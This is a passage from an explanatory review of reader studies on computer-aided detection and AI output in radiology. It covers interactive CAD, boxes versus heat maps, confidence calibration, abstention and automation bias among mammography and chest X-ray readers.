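Where the software had no mark, *c* was zero. This improved detection in the earlier work. Interactive CAD instead leaves the weighting to the reader. The zero means that a missing mark counts as evidence against cancer, so the method is meant to give the reader some reassurance when a query returns no mark.

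### The Nijmegen reader studies

Samulski and colleagues tested the workstation with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had some skill in reading mammograms. The nine readers assessed 120 Dutch screening cases with and without interactive CAD. Forty of the cases contained a malignant mass that the original screening had missed, and the other 80 were free of cancer.

Readers scored each finding from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the cutoff score for recall and calculated the share of cancers each reader correctly located at each cutoff. They averaged these shares over the cutoffs at which the reader would recall no more than 10% of the healthy women, so that a reader could not appear better just by recalling more women. The table shows the averages as percentages.

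| Readers | Unaided | Interactive CAD | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 25.2 | 39.2 | 33.0 |
| Radiologists | 24.9 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| All nine | 25.1 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

The gain from interactive CAD across all nine readers was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the non-radiologists. Three of the four radiologists improved, while the other fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. The same test applied to the radiologists alone gives p = 0.375. With only four readers, it could not have given a value below 0.125 even if all had improved.

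The radiologists did better when the formula combined their scores with the software's than when they used the software themselves. Nearly all of this difference came from the radiologist who got worse. That reader would have reached 37.0% with the formula. Samulski and colleagues suggest that this reader had too little training in how much weight to give the software.

Average reading time was 84.7 seconds per case without CAD and 85.9 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists' average rose from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds, which was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but would matter little in practice.

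*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared interactive CAD with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice. In one session they recorded their findings unaided, then again with the prompts switched on. In the other they used interactive CAD. The set included 80 cancers, 17 of which screening had missed.

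The researchers used a similar measure but allowed false alarms in up to 20% of cancer-free cases. The average was 0.57 for unaided reading and 0.62 with interactive CAD (p = 0.009), while prompts made no difference. The gain amounts to locating about four more of the 80 cancers at the same rate of false alarms. According to Health Imaging, the gain varied widely between readers, and the more experienced ones gained little or nothing because they already did well unaided.

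The comparison with prompts is harder to interpret. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the prompts were outlines without scores, while queried marks came with a score, so the scores may explain some of the benefit. The reported significance test also compares interactive CAD with unaided reading rather than with prompts, and a significant gain from one method but not the other does not prove that the two methods differ.

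AuntMinnieEurope also gives the readers' sensitivity as 84% with prompts (67 of 80 cancers) and 91% with interactive CAD (73 of 80). These figures are hard to reconcile with averages of about 0.6 and look more like the share of cancers that the software had marked in each mode. If so, readers using interactive CAD also had more correct marks available. Several of the researchers had financial ties to the medical technology industry, according to Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013).

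### What happens to each AI error

The effect of a wrong or correct mark depends on whether the reader clicks on the place.

| What the software has | Reader queries the place | Reader does not query it |
|---|---|---|
| A mark on healthy tissue | The mark may confirm a mistaken suspicion | The reader never sees the mark |
| No mark on a cancer | The empty reply may falsely reassure | The software has no effect |
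| A mark on a cancer | The mark supports a correct suspicion | The reader loses the help |

In the 2010 study, the software produced 546 false marks and 41 true ones. The average reader opened about half of the false marks (272) and 33 of the true ones, so only about one in nine of the marks that readers opened was correct.

At the usual threshold of 0.5 false marks per image, a conventional system would have shown about 137 false marks, about half as many as interactive readers saw. The protection came more from where false marks appeared than from how many readers saw, because a mark that appears only where the reader is already looking can't draw attention to a new place. Clicking habits also varied widely, with one radiologist opening 176 of the 587 marks and another opening 444.

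Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, studied what people do with the marks they open. In two experiments, more than 80 non-experts searched artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. They clicked on suspicious places to reveal marks with confidence scores, then decided whether to report a cluster. On average, they acted on 68% of the false marks they opened. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants with more traditional prompts acted on only 14%.

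However, the median participant looked at 48 false marks in the earlier experiment and 10 or 11 in these. Multiplying these counts by the acceptance rates gives about seven accepted false marks in either case. This rough estimate suggests that participants looked at fewer false marks but were more likely to accept each one, by about the same factor.

Even so, interactive CAD did not increase the overall number of false alarms, which averaged 0.26 per image without CAD and 0.22 with it. Traditional prompts had increased false alarms significantly. Interactive CAD probably avoided this because participants mostly accepted false marks on places they would have reported anyway.

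In each of Du-Crow and colleagues' interactive conditions, the median participant queried about 100 places that had no mark. On average, participants reported a cluster at 3% of them. The researchers think participants may have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that a place was harmless. That would help at harmless places but mislead at the 4 of 40 clusters in each image set that also had no mark. The 3% covers both kinds of place, so it does not show how many real clusters participants dismissed. In the 2010 mammography study, the software did not mark 7 of the 40 cancers, and Samulski and colleagues did not report results for those seven separately.

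A simple calculation shows how much reassurance an empty reply should give. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers, and also marks 10% of the harmless places that readers query. A reader thinks a place has a 50% chance of being cancer, clicks on it and gets no mark. The chance of cancer is now

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

The reader is right to be less worried, but a 10% chance of cancer is still well above the 2% threshold for BI-RADS category 4 ("suspicious"). The true chance would be higher if the software tends to miss the same subtle cancers that make human readers hesitate.

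An empty reply can also mean several things. The software may have scored the place just below its threshold, found nothing, or not looked for that type of abnormality. An interface could avoid some false reassurance by showing which applies.

**Overlooked cancers.** The average reader in the 2010 study neither queried nor reported 5 of the 41 true marks (12%). Radiologists overlooked an average of 6.5 and non-radiologists 3.8. Ordinary prompts would have pointed to these places. Samulski and colleagues take the low share as evidence that perceptual oversights are uncommon.

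It may be higher in practice, though, because these readers had reasons to search unusually hard. They knew roughly how many cases contained cancer and that they only had to look for masses and distorted tissue. The researchers also told them to mark at least one finding in every case that was not obviously normal. Samulski and colleagues suggest showing the most suspicious marks that readers did not query, after they finish the reading. This could recover some of the overlooked cancers, but it would also bring back some false marks that readers had not asked to see.

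### Experiments with lay participants

In *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. When marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software were visible from the start, students were much more likely to overlook a T that the software had missed, especially when only 10% of images contained one. When the software showed its output only after a click, its misses did not affect performance, according to AuntMinnie. The researchers compared each design with no CAD, but did not compare the two designs directly.

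Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing marks automatically with making them optional. The study used real mammograms, with cancers added digitally to 10% of them, and nineteen students provided usable data. In the automatic condition, marks appeared with the image. In the optional condition, students gave an answer first and then chose whether to see the marks. Choosing to see them revealed any marks on the whole image, whereas readers using the Nijmegen system queried a single location.

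Students asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and they did not ask significantly more or less often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers when the marks were optional and 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarms on healthy images were lower with optional marks, at 17% compared with 30%. The extra misses occurred mainly where the software had marked the cancer correctly. When the mark was missing or in the wrong place, the two conditions did not differ significantly.

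Requested marks may also be more persuasive. Students who asked for the marks and saw a false one on a healthy image raised more false alarms than students who saw false marks automatically. But the students who asked may have done so mostly for images that already looked suspicious, which would produce the same result.

In a second experiment, Kunar removed the choice and always showed the marks after the first answer. Students missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and false alarms did not change significantly. Showing the marks later improved results when the mark was in the wrong place but made them slightly worse when it was correct, with students missing 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%. Kunar therefore recommends that clinical systems always show the marks after an initial reading. This experiment favours reading first more clearly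 than the studies with radiologists do.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested AI advice on request, among other designs, outside medicine. In the study, 199 people received AI advice on a task about the nutritional content of meals. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer first. People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with these three designs than when they saw the advice immediately. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the three designs than others did.

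These results carry over to clinicians only in part. In Kunar's second experiment, students took little more than a second on average to give their first answer, while the Nijmegen radiologists spent over a minute on a case. Lay participants also know less about where to look. Du-Crow and colleagues found that interactive CAD did not improve their participants' sensitivity, which was 67.3% unaided and 65.7% with CAD. They suggest that this may be partly because the artificial images had no anatomy to guide the search, and people can't query a target they haven't seen.

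Clinicians may also like the design better than lay participants do, since the radiologists in the 2010 study preferred interactive CAD to conventional prompts. Low use could still be a problem, because Kunar notes that the readers in Hupse and colleagues' study also made limited use of the queries.

### Combining queries with other output

Later systems have combined queries with other kinds of output. In *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (2019), Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues tested a system that let radiologists click on a region to see its score, but also gave them ordinary marks and a score for the whole examination. Radiologists performed better with the system than without it, but the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the queries.

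A visible examination score may also weaken the protection of hidden marks. Du-Crow and colleagues added a score to interactive CAD in their second experiment. Participants spent longer on images with high scores. On images scoring 8 or more out of 10, their false alarms rose by over a third, but they did not find significantly more targets. A hospital that wants readers to search independently would therefore have to hide the score as well as the marks.

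The case for hiding marks also depends on how many are false. The software in the 2010 study made 13 false marks for every true one, so hiding them removed many distractions but only a few useful warnings. With more accurate software, a larger share of the hidden marks would be correct, so readers would lose more useful warnings for each false mark they avoided.

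## The form of the output: labels, boxes, heat maps and confidence scores

Whether AI output appears immediately or only after a click, its form determines how much the reader can check when deciding whether to believe it. A reader can examine the area inside an outline and disagree, which is harder with the label "abnormal" because it doesn't show where to look.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which form protects best against wrong output. In one, radiologists made fewer errors when a box surrounded the suspicious region. In another, physicians agreed more quickly with boxed advice, including when it was wrong. Numerical confidence scores help only if high scores tend to accompany correct output, and a reader can't tell whether they do from a single case.

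### What each form lets the reader check

A bare label such as "normal" or "abnormal" applies to the whole image, so a reader who doubts it does not know where to look again. It also hides how close the case was to the operating threshold, and the veterinary experiment showed that a flag can strongly sway readers in borderline cases. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, a radiologist complains that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

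A category such as BI-RADS 4 is more specific. The reader can compare the image with the published criteria for that category, but has to guess which feature led the software to choose it. Categories can also be broad. Category 4 covers cancer risks from 2% to 95%, so two readers could accept it while assuming quite different risks.

A box or outline marks a location, so the reader can check whether anything is there and whether it looks like disease, but it doesn't show why the location was marked. The absence of a box implies that nothing is wrong in a region, which the reader can check only by searching it.

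Software usually calculates a heat map after the AI has produced its answer. The reader can check whether the coloured area is relevant to the diagnosis, but not how the AI interpreted it. The same colours over the heart could appear with a correct or an incorrect diagnosis of heart failure.

Some systems show a similar past case next to the patient's image so the reader can compare the two. But if the software picks a typical example of its own diagnosis, and that diagnosis is wrong, the reader sees a clear example of the wrong disease. Also showing the closest example of a competing diagnosis would allow a fairer comparison.

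A numerical confidence score is the hardest form of output to check, because a clinician can't confirm or refute "82%" from a single image. Checking it requires comparing many such scores with the final diagnoses.

### Outlines on chest radiographs

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the radiographs showed lung cancer. The radiologists believed they were testing several AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen all the results, making 78 correct and 12 wrong. Eight of the wrong results were false positives and four were false negatives. One radiologist recognized the deception, so the analysis covers the other five.

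The first session had no AI. In the next two, a corner of the image showed the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter read the result aloud. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept in one of these sessions and deleted in the other. In the last session, the radiologists were again told that the results would be kept, and a box surrounded the suspicious region whenever the result was "Abnormal". The table shows the error rates on the 12 cases with wrong AI results.

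| | No AI | Label, kept | Label, deleted | Label and box, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 cases called normal) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded CT scans (8 cases called abnormal) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers with the box than with the label alone (p = 0.04). The small fall in unneeded scans could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the difference in missed cancers was two or three readings.

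The benefit is also strange, because none of those four radiographs had a box that could have helped the radiologists catch the mistake. Boxes appeared only with "Abnormal" results, so in all three AI sessions the radiologists saw only the word "Normal" on these images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for those called normal. Another possible reason is that the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same radiographs for the fourth time.

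The eight false-positive results are a better test of whether readers can use an outline to reject a wrong finding. In 40 readings of these results, the box prevented about two unneeded scans. When the AI result was correct, the radiologists recommended CT for more of the cancers with the box than with the label alone (p < 0.001). The experiment therefore supports outlines more strongly when the AI is correct than when it is wrong.

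Telling radiologists that the AI results would be deleted had a similar effect to the box. Unneeded scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI result when there is a record of the disagreement. The effect may be stronger in practice, where a stored result could become evidence in a lawsuit. The researchers did not test a box with deleted results, so nobody knows whether combining them would help more than either alone.

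### Boxes compared with example images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician judged eight chest X-rays. They opened each X-ray without AI, then saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI system, which they could accept, modify or reject. The AI diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two.

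Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the suggested diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of that diagnosis from an earlier patient. The table shows how often the physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Example image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

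Boxes were clearly better when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, physicians did badly with either form, and the difference of 2.5 percentage points between them was not significant. On these figures, boxes would give higher overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than three out of four cases. The experiment had no group without AI, so it does not show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused.

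The warning about reliance comes from a different measure, called "simple trust", which combines whether physicians agreed with the advice and how fast they decided. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. But looking at a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays, so some of the difference may reflect viewing time. With wrong advice, physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on a box and 23.5 on an example image.

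Individual cases suggest where boxes help and where they may do harm. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box diagnosed it, compared with 46% of those with an example image. A box suits a small finding like this, which a reader concentrating on the lungs could easily miss. On a normal X-ray that the AI had labelled as pneumonia, only 6 of 28 physicians with a box got the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with an example image. The numbers are small, though, and in some other cases with wrong advice, physicians with a box did slightly better.

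### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps could show clinicians when an AI was using the wrong evidence, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who cared for hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

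Each participant first judged two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model linked excess weight with heart failure and that its map highlighted body fat.

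Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that level, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to biased predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have made the loss slightly worse or prevented almost two-thirds of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that these heat maps did not mitigate the harm. Even at the upper end of the interval, participants would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

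### Why a visible region helps in one study and not in another

These experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they compared different things. Bernstein and colleagues added a box to a label, Jabbour and colleagues added a heat map to a prediction, and Prinster and colleagues compared a box with an example image. Only the first two tested whether showing a region is better than not showing one. In both, when the AI was wrong, readers made slightly fewer errors if they saw the region, but most of the harm from the wrong output remained.

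How much a box helps also depends on the type of error. If it surrounds ordinary lung tissue, a radiologist can see that the AI has marked the wrong place. If it surrounds a real shadow that the AI has misinterpreted, it draws attention to the feature that makes the error plausible. Many of the false marks in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues were of this second type, lying on harmless vessel loops that can resemble an aneurysm. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation helped radiologists verify individual lesions but not judge how the AI had combined them into a stage.

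Readers also need enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could benefit from the heat maps only if they realised that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia and that a model can learn such shortcuts. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

Specialists may be better at rejecting a misplaced region, but they have less to gain from a correct one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which correct advice came with annotations on chest X-rays. Internal medicine and emergency physicians became significantly more accurate, while radiologists improved only slightly but became more confident. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, both radiologists and other physicians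 showed more simple trust in boxed advice, so expertise does not guarantee a slower, more critical look.

The way researchers plant an error affects how easily readers can detect it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI's answer were both correct or both wrong. A correct explanation attached to a wrong answer misled people into agreeing, and an inaccurate explanation attached to a correct answer also did harm. Heat maps appeared very effective in the Milan mammography study, possibly because they contradicted the altered categories. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, radiologists prepared the boxes to imitate a realistic, high-performing system, which probably made the wrong advice more believable.

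A useful explanation would look wrong whenever the AI's answer was wrong. Developers can test for this by collecting an AI system's real errors and asking readers whether the explanations make those errors easier to spot. Average results are a poor substitute for this test. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

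Written reasons have the same weakness. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which 10 readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from large language models, AI systems that generate text. Higher-quality written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). In one case, a patient's chest wall mass was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, but the model suggested a synovial sarcoma. Its persuasive rationale cited a well-defined nodule with strong, uneven enhancement on CT, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

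### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Among all outputs with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every stated confidence *c*,

P(output correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*

To check this, a hospital can group past cases by stated confidence and count the correct outputs in each group. The table shows an example with invented figures for 1,000 cases.

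| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct outputs | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 75% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 85% | 300 | 231 | 77% |
| 95% | 400 | 332 | 83% |

This AI is overconfident. Its expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is 8.2 percentage points. This is the average gap between stated and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. The average doesn't show that the gap is largest at the highest confidence scores, where readers have most reason to relax. A reader who takes "95%" literally expects 20 errors in those 400 cases, but there are 68.

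Even with perfect calibration, 20 of the 400 outputs would be wrong, and readers would probably check them less carefully than the rest. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. An AI that gave every case in the table a confidence of 76% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help readers tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Calibration can fail when the software is used on a new group of patients. Suppose a cancer score of 80% is accurate in a test set where half the women have cancer. The odds of cancer at that score are 4 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in the whole set, so a score of 80% corresponds to a fourfold increase in the odds. In the German screening study, about 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, so the starting odds were 6 to 994. Multiplying by four gives 24 to 994, or a risk of about 2.4%, but the software will still show 80% unless someone recalibrates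 it.

Good average calibration can also hide errors in a subgroup. The model that associated old age with pneumonia would give high scores to many older patients without pneumonia, but its average calibration could still look good if its scores for younger patients were accurate.

The interface should also make clear what the number measures. A 10% risk of cancer is fairly strong evidence that a lesion is benign, but 10% confidence in a diagnosis barely supports it.

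### Combining the AI's number with one's own judgement

Readers can misuse even a well-calibrated score. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

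An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose half of similar patients have a disease, and the reader and the AI each put this patient's chance at 70%. If their judgements rest on separate evidence, the combined chance is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

If the reader and the AI both rely on the same shadow, the AI's output adds little information, and the chance remains close to 70%. A reader who overlooks this becomes too confident whenever they and the AI make the same mistake.

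### Experiments with displayed confidence

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, according to RSNA. Later experiments suggest that readers respond to such numbers, but not always in ways that protect them from this bias.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without AI and then ten with each of four increasingly detailed displays. The first showed only the AI's classification. The second added probabilities, the third highlighted the suspected tumour, and the fourth distinguished areas of high and low confidence. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

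High confidence scores increased trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement, and clinicians took longer to decide. That caution is useful if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low. All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparisons. Agreeing was also easier than disagreeing, because clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement with the AI below 3 out of 5.

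In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, the stated confidence varied at random between 65% and 94%, so diagnoses given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct than those given with low confidence. The stated confidence had no significant effect on how confident the physicians were. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the stated confidence was high. Radiologists did clearly better with boxes only if the stated confidence was low. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so the stated confidence may not have caused these differences.

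Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested the effect of wrong risk percentages. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. For about half of the readings, the researchers changed the estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table shows how often the residents recommended the right next step, as judged by two breast radiologists.

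| Residents | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The early-stage residents made errors even though they had some doubts about the wrong estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 3 for the wrong estimates and 4 for the correct ones. Advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1. The study does not show whether the percentage was more misleading than a label would have been, because every case included both a percentage and an interpretation. The study also had no condition without AI. Reading a written description is easier in one respect than reading a mammogram, because someone has already found and described the lesion.

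Showing uncertainty can make readers less cautious. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. This is a benefit if they spent less time on reliable outlines and more on doubtful ones, but trust and speed alone do not show whether they caught more errors.

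Readers may also adopt the AI's confidence as their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found this outside medicine. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), another non-clinical experiment, participants were about 0.25 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high, but only 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also raised people's confidence, but accuracy was 48.8% with explanations and 49.8% with the AI's answer alone.

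In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, readers became more confident in both their correct and their incorrect answers when they had AI support. Confidence became a poorer guide to whether students and general dentists were right, but it was a better guide for dental radiologists. Among the radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, about twice as often as the BI-RADS category did, and it rose much more often than it fell. If a workflow asks for a second opinion only when the reader is unsure, wrong AI output could remove the doubt that would have prompted the request.

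A hospital that wants to display confidence scores should first compare them with confirmed diagnoses from its own patients. A small sample can reveal large errors. For example, if the AI is correct in 83 of 100 confirmed cases that it scored at 95% confidence, its accuracy is 83% with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the score is too high. To detect problems in older patients or on a particular scanner, the hospital would need a similar number of cases from each group.

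## Withholding weak or uncertain output

If an AI's low-scoring output is often wrong, a department may prefer to hide it from readers. One way is to raise the operating threshold, which removes weaker marks, so an image with only weak marks looks the same as one on which the software found nothing. The other is abstention, in which the interface shows that the AI is not providing a result for a case or a particular diagnosis.

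Hiding weak marks and abstaining both remove some wrong output, but they can also lead readers to miss disease. Readers tend to take an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is wrong, so hiding a weak but correct mark can be worse than having no AI. Abstention should avoid this, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that clinicians who were told the AI had abstained still missed more disease than they did without AI.

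### How readers interpret an unmarked image

The absence of a mark is evidence, and its strength depends on the threshold for showing marks. In an invented example, 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the AI's scores fall into three bands.

| AI score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 994 | 35 |
| Weak | 18 | 1,988 | 9 |
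| Very low | 6 | 6,958 | 0.9 |

With a low threshold, the software marks everyone in the first two bands. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the unmarked women has cancer, so readers have good reason to feel reassured. If the department hides the weak marks, the number of marked women falls from 3,036 to 1,030, but the unmarked group contains 24 cancers instead of 6, and its cancer risk is about three times as high. Nothing on the screen shows the difference, so a reader who has learned to trust unmarked images will probably keep trusting them.

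Abstaining on weak scores would keep them separate from the very low ones. A "no opinion" notice would still carry information, because the women who received it would have a higher risk than the average of 6 per 1,000. It would also appear on a fifth of all examinations, often enough for readers to start ignoring it.

In *The message matters*, changing the wording of a yes-or-no CAD recommendation affected how well people detected cancers when cancers were rare.

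### The Nottingham mammography study

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham measured what happens when AI leaves a cancer unmarked. They published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial AI, which marked regions that scored at least 10 out of 100. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases, falsely marked healthy tissue in another 14, and was correct in the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

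Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found ten without AI and five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on these images with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

Surprisingly, readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women when they saw the AI's false-positive marks than when they read unaided. Median specificity in those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%. The scores shown with the marks may explain this. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when unaided. Only two did so when they saw the AI's three marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10. A reader already worried about a region may have found a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring.

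The unaided session always came first, so practice may also have contributed. Even with AI, readers recalled most of the healthy women in this group. In other experiments, including the chest radiograph study by Bernstein and colleagues, false-positive output did harm.

The Nottingham researchers advise manufacturers to choose algorithms and thresholds that minimise the AI's false negatives, because readers may dismiss its false positives. They also advise against increasing the number of marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These recommendations conflict for a given AI model, because lowering the threshold to mark more cancers also adds marks elsewhere, so satisfying both would require a more accurate model.

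The advice about thresholds is also an inference, because the study used only one threshold. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limitations that the researchers acknowledge: few cases with true-negative output, software from a single manufacturer, and readers with little experience using AI.

### A threshold calibrated for screening

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how the AI's threshold can shift the threshold that readers apply themselves. Three Swedish breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Each examination had two readings, followed by a consensus discussion if either reader flagged it, as in ordinary Swedish screening. The software, also from Lunit, marked examinations scoring above 40 as positive, a threshold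 researchers had earlier chosen to match the average radiologist's specificity in routine screening.

With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124.

When the two readers changed an assessment, they nearly always changed it from positive to negative. One reader made 66 changes in that direction and two in the other, while the second reader made 102 and four. Most of the reversed assessments were BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign", so a negative AI result mainly led the readers to drop weak suspicions. For each reader, between 30% and 39% of the dropped category 3 suspicions were cancers.

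Whether this shift is harmful depends on how common cancer is. When the original radiologists read the same mammograms in routine screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. The study radiologists had probably noticed how many cancers they were seeing and become more willing to recall women. The AI then moved them back towards the standards of routine screening, which were too strict for a group in which half the women had cancer.

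A screening programme could not expect the same reduction in false alarms. If specificity rose by 19 percentage points among 1,000 women, of whom six had cancer, there would be 189 fewer false recalls, but the German programme recalls only about 42 women per 1,000 in total. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where cancer is more common, a threshold set for screening could make readers too willing to dismiss a suspicious finding.

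### An example with ten cancers

In a hypothetical example of ten women with cancer, readers find 85% of the cancers that the AI marks and 39% of those it leaves unmarked, compared with 71% without AI.

| What readers see | Marked cancers found | Other cancers found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine marked, one unmarked | 7.65 | 0.39 | 8.0 |
| Six marked, four unmarked | 5.10 | 1.56 | 6.7 |
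| Six marked, four shown as "no opinion" | 5.10 | 2.84 | 7.9 |
| No AI | – | 7.10 | 7.1 |

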